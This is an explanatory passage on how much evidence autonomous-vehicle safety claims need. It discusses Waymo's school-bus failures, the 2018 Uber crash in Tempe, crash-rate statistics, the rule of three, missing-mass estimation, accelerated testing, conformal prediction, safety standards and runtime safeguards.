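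Data problems and design problems become harder to tell apart as networks take over more decisions. An engineer can directly raise the priority of a construction zone in a system with separate rules, but networks trained to drive get their priorities from the examples and rewards used in training. A wrong priority could therefore itself be a data problem. Koopman suspects that Waymo's school-bus failures stem from a move towards end-to-end learning, but he presents this as speculation.

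### The 2018 crash in Tempe

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows that extra data can do little when the surrounding software is badly designed. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. The NTSB found in its final report in 2019 that the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact.

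The software switched between labels for the pedestrian, such as vehicle, bicycle and "other". Each time, it discarded her previous positions and so lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. Uber's developers had also not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When the software detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, a one-second delay held back the brakes. Uber had added the delay to stop false alarms from causing sudden braking. The safety driver, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking at a phone.

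A person pushing a bicycle is an unusual object for a detector, and more training examples might have kept the label stable, but they would not have restored the discarded positions or removed the delay. A system that kept tracking an object regardless of its label could have forecast her path without classifying her correctly.

Waymo's cars drive without a safety driver, and their failures at school buses and construction zones have had far milder consequences than the failures in Uber's test programme. Waymo also has a crash record long enough to compare with that of human drivers, which Uber's programme lacked.

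### Waymo's crash record

The best independent comparison is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers. It covers about 50 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Per mile, Waymo's cars were involved in 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries.

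The researchers first had to make the crash reports comparable. During the study period, companies had to report many minor incidents that an ordinary driver would never report to the police, such as scraping the car's underside while turning into a parking lot. A rule change in 2025 brought the reporting thresholds closer together. The researchers read the reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. This left 64 crashes in driverless operation, or 1.28 per million miles. The 68 per cent difference implies a human rate of about 4.0 per million miles.

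This method involves judgement, but small errors would not reverse such a large difference. The results varied by city, however. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where it had driven relatively little. The overall figure is therefore a poor guide to how its cars would compare with human drivers in a new city.

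Waymo's own mileage is now much larger, having reached 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025, including 10.7 million in Austin, according to Waymo, and more than 200 million by August 2026. The company says its safety data show that its cars are making roads safer. In January 2026, it told an Austin television station that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes injuring pedestrians than human drivers.

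Not all past miles were driven with the current software. The IIHS study ends in 2024, before the release that Waymo blames for the school-bus failures. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* considers two possibilities. If the cars had always passed school buses, Waymo either did not know or did not act until the videos appeared. If the behaviour was new, a long record with older software had failed to predict it. The recall report supports the second explanation for at least some of the passes. The older record is still relevant, since a new version presumably keeps much of the old software, but it does not necessarily apply to every situation.

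### How Waymo says it handles rare events

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) describes how the company uses closed-loop simulation to train and test its cars on rare events, such as a vehicle cutting across three freeway lanes. In this kind of simulation, the traffic reacts to the car. The simulator also supports reinforcement learning, in which a network improves by trying actions and receiving rewards.

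A separate AI system, the Waymo Critic, looks for undesirable driving in the millions of miles the fleet covers each week and in tens of billions of simulated miles. It helps engineers find failures to work on, much as Mobileye's Meteor is meant to. A different system, on board the car, checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws and can block it.

These are sensible responses to the problems with static datasets, because they do not depend on ordinary driving to supply enough rare events, and the check in the car does not depend on the driving network getting everything right. But both systems need to recognise what matters in the scene. A check against traffic law can stop a car from passing a school bus only if it has the right information about the bus's signals, and on 12 January a person supplied the wrong information.

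Waymo's own monitoring detected the school-bus problem. The company says field monitoring found the first event in its chronology, which dates from 22 September 2025. The update reached the last vehicle eight weeks later, and twelve of the citations that Waymo linked to the fault date from that period. Monitoring can therefore help to fix a fault sooner, but only after the cars have started to make the mistake on public roads.

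The crash record also cannot show how much of Waymo's safety comes from training on rare events, because its cars have lidar, radar and detailed maps, have no driver who could be drunk or tired, and can get help from people. To isolate the effect of rare-event training, Waymo would have to compare versions of its software that differ only in that training.

### Low crash rates and repeated failures

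Passing a stopped school bus adds nothing to a crash rate unless the car hits something. Let $e$ be the number of stopped school buses that the cars meet per million miles, $v$ the share that they pass illegally, and $h$ the chance that an illegal pass ends in a crash. The total crash rate is then

$$R = R_{\text{other}} + e\,v\,h.$$

Suppose the cars meet 1,000 stopped school buses per million miles and one illegal pass in 1,000 ends in a crash. These numbers are invented, though the first is in line with a fleet that drives two million miles a week and meets 2,000 stopped school buses in that time. If the cars illegally pass one bus in 400, those passes add 0.0025 crashes per million miles, which is far too few to notice when added to the 1.28 in the IIHS study.

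Even if the cars passed every bus, the total would rise only to 2.28, still 43 per cent below the human rate of 4.0. A fleet could therefore have an excellent crash record while always breaking one of the most important rules for protecting children. The children at those bus stops would bear the extra risk, and the benefits would be spread over everyone else on the road.

Software also repeats mistakes more predictably than a population of drivers does. About 98 per cent of people who received a school-bus ticket in Austin in the first semester did not receive a second, according to a police official quoted by Koopman. A ticket does not change a robotaxi's software, and every car running that software has the same weakness. Seven Waymos entered construction lanes on a single day in May. But one successful update can correct the whole fleet, whereas human drivers have to learn one at a time.

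People disagree about how much a repeated failure should count against a good average safety record. Koopman argues that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent driver in each specific situation. A reader of his second article replied that weaknesses in a few rare situations may be worth accepting if far fewer people die overall. Waymo does not use that argument to defend the violations. A product manager told Good Morning America that people should not expect perfection, but added that "just operating safely isn't enough" and that the cars must follow the rules.

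In practice, a failure can usually be addressed without taking the safer cars off the road. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving for about eight hours each school day, and Waymo refused. If human drivers had taken over those trips, the IIHS figures suggest there could have been more crashes, although the Austin figures do not show an advantage for Waymo. Koopman proposed narrower measures, such as avoiding scheduled bus stops or treating every stopped school bus as if its signals were on. Waymo had restricted its cars in a similar way within a day of the flooding incident. Waymo's average crash record is an argument against shutting down the service, but not against keeping its cars away from school buses until the problem is fixed.

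## How much evidence a performance guarantee needs

A good average crash record can hide repeated failures in rare situations, so a guarantee about school buses or strollers needs separate tests. Showing statistically that the failure rate is low enough for traffic often requires at least tens of thousands of encounters with one such situation. Developers can use fewer if they make assumptions about the road, the simulator or the system, but those assumptions are usually least well supported for situations missing from the data.

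### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a share $p$ of encounters, and the encounters are independent. It gets through $n$ of them without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. A developer who has seen no failures can rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, every $p$ that would make such a run less than 5 per cent likely. The bound is the value at which the probability is exactly 5 per cent:

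$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, a developer needs about 30,000 encounters without a miss (3 × 10,000) to show with 95% confidence that a system misses a pedestrian in at most one encounter in 10,000. If the system misses once, the multiplier rises from 3 to 4.7, and the developer needs about 47,000 encounters in total.

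Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, applied this calculation to whole vehicles. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that its own rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances for two harder tasks:

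| What the fleet has to show, at 95 per cent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate measured to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20 per cent below the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

At the mileage in the last row, a fleet that really is 20 per cent safer than human drivers has an 80 per cent chance of proving it. The 275 million miles in the first row is a minimum, because it assumes no deaths. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5 per cent chance of covering that distance without a death, and a fleet twice as safe would have a 22 per cent chance. Even a fleet ten times as safe would have at least one death about one time in four.

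When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo's cars have now driven more than 200 million, so the smallest of the fatality figures is within reach. Driving 8.8 billion miles would still take about 85 years at two million miles a week. Comparing crash rates takes much less driving because crashes are more common than deaths, and detecting a difference as large as the one the IIHS found takes even less. The human benchmark also changes. The death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

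In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Ladkin (2025) criticises a paper version of the RAND work for not mentioning two similar analyses from aerospace, published almost 25 years earlier.

It is hard to collect enough data to guarantee performance in a single rare scenario. If a test set contains 50 encounters with strollers and the system handles all of them, the upper bound on its miss rate is 3/50, or 6 per cent, so it could still miss one stroller in 17. Showing that the miss rate is at most one in 10,000 would take 30,000 stroller encounters without a miss. If people with strollers make up one pedestrian encounter in 20,000, a fleet would have to record 600 million pedestrian encounters to find that many.

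The 50 encounters also have to be independent. Suppose they come from ten strollers recorded five times each, and the system either detects a given stroller every time or never does. The developer then has only ten trials, and the bound is 26 per cent.

Making the same claim about many scenarios requires more evidence for each one. A developer who wants to be 95 per cent confident that 100 separate bounds all hold can test each at 99.95 per cent confidence, which replaces the 3 in the formula with 7.6.

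### From a balanced test to the road

Test designers often include more rare cases than a random sample would contain, because otherwise they could not measure performance on them. The overall failure rate in such a test is not the rate on the road. If group $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of encounters on the road, and the system fails in a share $r_k$ of that group's tests, the rate on the road is

$$r = \sum_k w_k r_k.$$

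Suppose a test contains 1,000 ordinary pedestrians and 1,000 people with strollers, who make up one encounter in 20,000 on the road. A developer compares two versions of a detector:

| Version | Ordinary pedestrians missed | People with strollers missed | Failure rate in the test | Failure rate on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 2 | 100 | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| New | 10 | 20 | 1.5% | 1.0% |

The new version looks more than three times better in the test but would fail five times as often on the road. The developer also needs separate failure rates for strollers and ordinary pedestrians, because the road average obscures the rate for strollers and the balanced average obscures the rate for ordinary pedestrians.

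The weights $w_k$ are estimated from recordings, so they contain errors, and they change when a service moves to a city with more strollers. An untested group has a weight but no measured failure rate, so the sum cannot include it. Importance weighting has the same limit in training because it cannot reweight groups that have no examples.

### When the system changes

The rule of three assumes that every trial tested the same system. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, notes that each software update, perhaps every week, may invalidate earlier experience. If a fleet drives two million miles between updates without a death, each version, judged only on its own miles, could still cause up to 150 deaths per 100 million miles, about 138 times the human rate in the RAND calculation.

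Evidence from an older version of the software is still useful after an update, because most of the software usually stays the same. A developer can replay recorded encounters through both versions and count how often they act differently. If the old version fails in at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of encounters and the two versions differ in a fraction $d$, the new version fails in at most $\varepsilon + d$. For example, if the old bound is 1 in 10,000 and the versions differ in 1 encounter in 1,000, the new bound is 11 in 10,000. The developer can lower this bound by checking the encounters in which the versions differ.

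Retraining makes it hard to keep $d$ small. Training a network on more strollers changes parameters it also uses for cars and adults, so its outputs can shift in scenes without strollers. A replay also cannot show how other road users would have reacted to the new version. Re-balancing can therefore improve performance on a rare case while weakening the evidence about performance in other cases.

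Safe miles can support a stronger safety claim if engineers already have good reasons for confidence. Another contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* argues that nobody would develop a vehicle without such reasons, so the useful question is how much driving adds to them. Suppose a fleet must be either ten times safer than human drivers or ten times more dangerous. Fifty million miles without a death are about 220 times as likely if it is safer. After those miles, engineers who began with even odds would be 99.5 per cent confident that the fleet is safer, while those who began with 1 per cent confidence would reach only 69 per cent. The contributor concludes that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on how confident engineers were beforehand.

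### Estimating how much is still unknown

A guarantee covering all encounters also requires an upper limit on the probability that the vehicle will meet a kind of situation its developers have never recorded. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the problem of estimating it to work by Alan Turing and Irving Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s.

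Suppose situations of kind $j$ occur with probability $p_j$, and a fleet records $n$ independent situations. Kind $j$ is missing from the recordings with probability $(1-p_j)^n$, so the expected missing mass is

$$\mathbb{E}[M] = \sum_j p_j (1-p_j)^n.$$

Now let $f_1$ be the number of kinds that the fleet recorded exactly once. Its expected value, divided by $n$, is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_1]}{n} = \sum_j p_j (1-p_j)^{n-1}.$$

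The two sums are almost equal, which gives the Good–Turing estimate, $M \approx f_1/n$. If many kinds turned up only once, there are probably many others that didn't turn up at all.

For example, suppose a fleet records 100,000 encounters and engineers sort them into 400 kinds, 60 of which appear only once. The estimated missing mass is 60/100,000, or 0.06 per cent. If a fleet has 100,000 encounters a day, about 60 of them would be of kinds missing from the data.

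This estimate gives the value of $a$, the share of absent cases, in the overall bound $(1-a)\varepsilon + a$. If the system fails in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters of known kinds, and the developer assumes it fails in every encounter of an unknown kind, the bound is about 7 in 10,000. Unknown kinds account for 6 of those 7, so further improvement on known kinds would hardly lower the bound.

However, an estimate alone does not bound the missing mass. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on discovery through AI, gives the error of the Good–Turing method as roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$, leaving out some smaller factors. With 100,000 encounters, that is about 0.3 per cent, five times the estimate. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no method can accurately estimate the missing mass relative to its size for every possible distribution.

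Checking the estimate repeatedly can also mislead, because a developer who stops testing as soon as it looks low enough may have stopped when it was low by chance. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, derived an upper bound that remains valid whenever the developer stops. They tested it on records of coding agents, not vehicles. The basic method requires test inputs drawn from the same distribution as those in service, and an extension allows for a known difference between the two.

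*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea from kinds missing from the data to kinds with too few examples. By the same reasoning, if kinds seen at most ten times make up 900 of the 100,000 encounters, the chance that the next encounter belongs to a kind seen fewer than ten times, including never, is about 0.9 per cent. This is 15 times the chance that it belongs to a kind never seen before.

### What counts as a kind

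The estimate depends on how engineers sort the encounters. The same 100,000 recordings might give these results:

| How engineers sort the encounters | Kinds | Seen once | Estimated missing mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, cyclist, car and other broad classes | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| Type of object and what it is doing | 400 | 60 | 0.06% |
| The same, with weather and lighting | 6,000 | 2,500 | 2.5% |
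| Every detail of the scene | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100% |

Nothing appears to be missing when the classes are broad, because a double stroller counts as another pedestrian encounter. But if the classes include every detail, each encounter is new and the estimate is useless. A sensible class groups situations that the system tends to handle alike, but developers cannot easily tell in advance which those are.

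One solution is to classify failures instead of situations. Under one definition Li and colleagues suggest, a failure is new only if the fixes for earlier failures would not have prevented it. For example, if making the detector report single strollers also makes it report double ones, missing either is the same kind of failure. The estimate then covers only new kinds of failure, which is closer to what a safety argument needs.

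Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, used German highway recordings to measure how the number of categories affects the amount of data needed. A network sorted three-second scenes with up to nine vehicles into 64, 128 or 253 categories. They then calculated how many scenes a dataset needs for 95 per cent confidence that it contains every known category, plus any unknown one that makes up at least 0.1 per cent of traffic. It needs 3,853 scenes for 64 categories, 29,986 for 128 and 35,773 for 253.

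Roßberg and colleagues' training set had 9,841 scenes, so it met the first standard for completeness but fell far short of the second. The jump probably comes from categories that contained only about one scene. By the rule of three, finding a category with a frequency of 1 in 9,841 takes about 29,500 scenes. For an unknown category with a frequency of 0.001 per cent, all three versions required about 300,000 scenes, which is also close to the rule of three. The data had been adjusted to even out the numbers of lane changes and ordinary driving, so these frequencies don't show how often the categories occur on the road.

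### Koopman's heavy tail

The missing mass shrinks as a fleet drives more, but it may shrink very slowly. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary roads on which a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles. The first road has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. After a billion miles of testing, the developers have seen each kind about ten times and may have fixed them all.

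The second road has 100,000 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. After a billion miles, the developers have again seen about 1,000 surprises, but nearly every one was of a different kind, so they have seen only 1 per cent of the kinds. Fixing all of those increases the average distance between surprises from 1 million to 1.01 million miles.

The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind can distinguish the two roads. It is close to zero on the first, where almost none of the 1,000 surprises is the only one of its kind, and 99 per cent on the second, where about 990 are. A developer who logs surprises could therefore find out how heavy the tail is by counting repeats, and outsiders would learn more from that count, if it were published, than from the total mileage.

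Koopman's numbers are assumptions, and he puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" in his slides. His example also assumes that each kind needs its own fix. ReCogDrive learned to brake for animals from edited scenes with only pedestrians and cars, so one fix can sometimes cover many kinds. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), his summary of a related paper, Koopman accepts that generalising from recorded data will help, and adds that vehicles will need to detect when they have met a surprise.

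Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that the main difficulty is how rarely anything dangerous happens in a complex environment, and that it makes no essential difference whether the distribution has a long tail. This is a reasonable position for training a network, but Koopman's example is a good reply when the task is finding and fixing faults, because surprises are equally rare on his two roads and only the number of kinds of surprise differs.

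### The curse of rarity and accelerated testing

Liu and Feng state their "curse of rarity" as a theorem about training. Suppose dangerous events have probability $p$, and ordinary examples add only noise to the estimate of the direction in which training should move the network. An estimate from all the data then has at least $1/p$ times the variance of one that leaves out the ordinary examples' contributions. If $p$ is one in a million, the variance is at least a million times as high.

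The proof assumes that ordinary examples contribute nothing on average and that the size of an example's contribution does not depend on whether it is dangerous. The first assumption is doubtful for detection, because a network that has learned to detect ordinary pedestrians has already learned much of what it needs to detect a person with a stroller. Liu and Feng also write that methods such as re-balancing can usually handle imbalances only up to about 1,000 to 1, while imbalances in safety-critical perception often exceed 1,000,000 to 1.

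The first assumption fits testing much better, because an uneventful simulated drive contains almost no information about crashes. Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), trained the surrounding traffic to make dangerous moves, such as cutting in, at selected moments and to drive naturally the rest of the time. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of a traffic sequence $x$ in natural driving and $q(x)$ its probability in the test. The natural crash rate is

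$$\Pr(\text{crash}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\!\left[\Pr(\text{crash} \mid x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\right].$$

This is importance weighting applied to testing. If the test makes a sequence of moves 1,000 times as common as it is on the road, a crash in that sequence counts as a thousandth of a crash.

On a simulated two-lane highway, the test car crashed in 3.2 of every 1,000 400-metre drives, compared with 1.6 of every 10 million in natural traffic. After weighting, the two rates agreed within the precision of the experiment. Estimating the rate to within 30 per cent took about 91,000 drives instead of 190 million. Feng and colleagues then drove a real car among simulated vehicles on two test tracks. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million under natural conditions.

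The method needs $q(x) > 0$ for every naturally occurring sequence that could end in a crash, and it needs the correct $P(x)$. If the traffic model makes sudden cut-ins three times too rare, crashes from cut-ins get a third of the weight they should. A movement the model cannot produce adds nothing to the estimate, however many tests the developer runs. Feng and colleagues varied the roads and the behaviour of surrounding vehicles but not, for example, the weather. Their result is strong evidence about rare combinations of ordinary moves, but it does not measure how often a detector misses a stroller.

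In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a driving test for outside assessors that uses this method. One half works like a human driving test, with fixed scenarios at several levels of difficulty. The other puts the car in accelerated traffic to estimate its crash rate and find failures nobody had listed. They include the first half partly because, in a study they cite, over 90 per cent of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A safety assessment therefore has to cover more than rare cases.

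An unbiased estimate for simulated traffic can still be wrong for real traffic. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, explains that a simulator less demanding than reality creates false confidence. Only 61 of the studies report measurements from more than one of four areas: sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A simulator can closely match real camera images and still differ from reality in whether the car crashes.

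Accelerated tests estimate probabilities because correct driving is hard to define precisely enough to prove that a car does it. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) gives the example of a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it. Whether this is correct depends on how much it endangers other people. The paper instead estimates how often a safety measure, such as time to collision, falls below a threshold.

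### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a network's answers into ranges that contain the truth with a chosen probability. To apply it to forecasting, a developer sets aside $n$ recorded movements that the network has not trained on and measures the forecast error for each. For 95 per cent coverage, the developer sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position $0.95(n+1)$, rounded up. With 999 movements, that is the 950th error. If that error is 3.1 metres, the system draws a circle of that radius around each new forecast position.

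If the new movement comes from the same source as the other 999, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the chance that it is among the smallest 950 is at least 95 per cent. This reasoning holds however good or bad the network is, but a poor network needs larger circles to reach the same coverage.

The 95 per cent coverage is an average over all road users, so it can be lower for people with strollers. A developer can calibrate separately for this group, but 50 examples can guarantee coverage of at most 50/51, or about 98 per cent. Guaranteeing a miss rate of one in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 examples. The guarantee does not cover a double stroller that is absent from the calibration data, because it does not come from the same source as those data.

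The car's driving can also break the assumption, because pedestrians may move differently when the car slows down. A circle that contains the pedestrian's true position helps only if the planner can find a path around it. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) links conformal prediction to the missing mass, but for generative models rather than vehicles.

### What standards and regulators require

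ISO 21448 is the international standard for hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as when a working detector misses a stroller. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains that the standard divides scenarios by whether developers know of them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour, and that the goal is to shrink the group that is both unknown and hazardous. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes the process. Developers identify hazards, set criteria for acceptable risk, and look for system weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them. If the risk is too high, they change the system. They then test the known scenarios, search for unknown ones and evaluate the remaining risk.

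Developers have to use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown scenarios is low enough, according to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024). The standard suggests 16 ways to evaluate the remaining risk but sets no numerical limit. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes an example from an earlier version of the standard. Developers find out how often rear-end collisions happen without automatic emergency braking, then calculate how many kilometres of data they need to show that the hazardous event is rarer than that.

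A set of test scenarios can cover everything in the recordings and still be incomplete, because the recordings may lack something that matters in the operational design domain. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) distinguishes how well the scenarios cover the recordings from how well the recordings cover the domain. Developers can assess the first by comparing the scenarios with the recordings, but the second depends on what they have not recorded. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if unknown hazards have a heavy-tailed distribution, finding enough of them may cost more than any developer can afford, and it therefore considers monitoring in service essential.

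ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is specific to AI in road vehicles and covers how developers specify, check and maintain datasets, including gaps in the data that could cause hazards. Under UL 4600, developers write a safety case for the whole vehicle, justify their training data and tests in it, and keep checking its claims against experience in service. Neither standard sets how many examples of a rare case are enough. Koopman (2025), in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, questions whether the usual definition of a safety case suits autonomous vehicles, because it refers to a given operating environment, while roads keep changing and nobody can describe them completely.

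The UN regulation adopted in June 2026 also relies on a safety case and monitoring in service. The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles gives an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 miles per hour. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. In the United States, the federal investigations of Waymo and California's freeway ban followed failures on public roads.

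### Safeguards outside the learned model

Developers also add safeguards that do not rely on the network having learned every case. If a safeguard treats all solid objects alike, developers can test it on many kinds of object together, which requires far less data than guaranteeing performance on each kind separately.

The simplest safeguard is to narrow the operational design domain. If the domain excludes snow, the guarantee doesn't have to cover it. But developers can exclude only the conditions they have thought of, and a car limited to dry city streets in daylight can still encounter double strollers. The car also has to detect when it is leaving the domain. If a storm starts mid-trip, the car needs a way to stop safely in conditions it was not approved for.

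Rule-based checks can block a dangerous plan. In the design that Koopman described in 2018, a complex "doer" plans the path, and a much simpler "checker" stops the car if the plan leaves a region known to be safe. Engineers can verify the checker with traditional methods, so the doer can contain a neural network that they cannot verify. But the checker still needs accurate information about what is on the road. If the doer and checker use the same detector and the detector misses a stroller, the checker allows a path through it. Koopman's slides list methods for validating control and planning software, but have only question marks beside machine learning.

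The rules also depend on physical assumptions. The distance a car needs to stop for a stationary object is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2b},$$

where $v$ is its speed, $t$ the reaction time and $b$ the deceleration. At 50 km/h, with half a second to react and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared on a dry road, the car needs 19 metres. On ice, with 1 metre per second squared, it needs 103 metres. A check that assumes a dry road will approve plans that end in a crash on ice. A check that always assumes ice would hold the car to about 20 km/h if it had to stop within the same 19 metres.

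In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) found that allowing for the worst case in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules with provably safe following distances, can severely restrict how the car drives, and that in some situations the rules cannot guarantee safety at all. Even on a dry road, a car travelling at 50 km/h cannot stop within 14 metres, so if a woman steps out at that distance, the car would have to have slowed down before she appeared to stop in time.

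A runtime monitor checks for unfamiliar input and slows or stops the car when it finds any. False alarms limit its usefulness. Suppose a monitor catches 95 per cent of unfamiliar scenes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary ones, and one scene in 100,000 is unfamiliar. In a million scenes, it would catch nine or ten of the ten unfamiliar ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Developers will be tempted to raise the threshold, as Uber did in effect when it delayed braking to suppress false alarms. Developers also measure the detection rate on unfamiliar scenes that somebody has collected, so it may not hold for others.

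Independent sensing can reduce the evidence required. If a camera system and a lidar system each miss one pedestrian in 100, and their misses are unrelated, both miss the same pedestrian only once in 10,000 encounters. Showing a 1 per cent miss rate takes about 300 error-free tests for each system, while showing the combined rate directly takes about 30,000. However, heavy rain can blind both sensors, and two networks trained on the same recordings can both fail on cases those recordings lack. If a shared cause makes both systems fail in just one encounter in 500, the combined miss rate rises to about one in 480. Ruling out such shared failures directly takes about as many tests as assuming independence would avoid.

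Liu and Feng also suggest roadside sensors, which could detect a pedestrian behind a van before the car's own sensors can. They caution that the extra delay and complexity may lead to worse decisions in an emergency.

Remote assistance helps when a car can stop and wait. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, calls it "the unlikely hero" for unusual situations but calls for a serious examination of how well it works. It cannot help when a child runs into the road, because a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres a second. The assistant can also be wrong, as in Austin, or the car may not ask for help. Suppose a car asks in 90 per cent of the cases it would otherwise get wrong, and assistants answer 2 per cent of those questions wrongly. Nearly 12 per cent of the failures would remain, most of them because the car did not ask.
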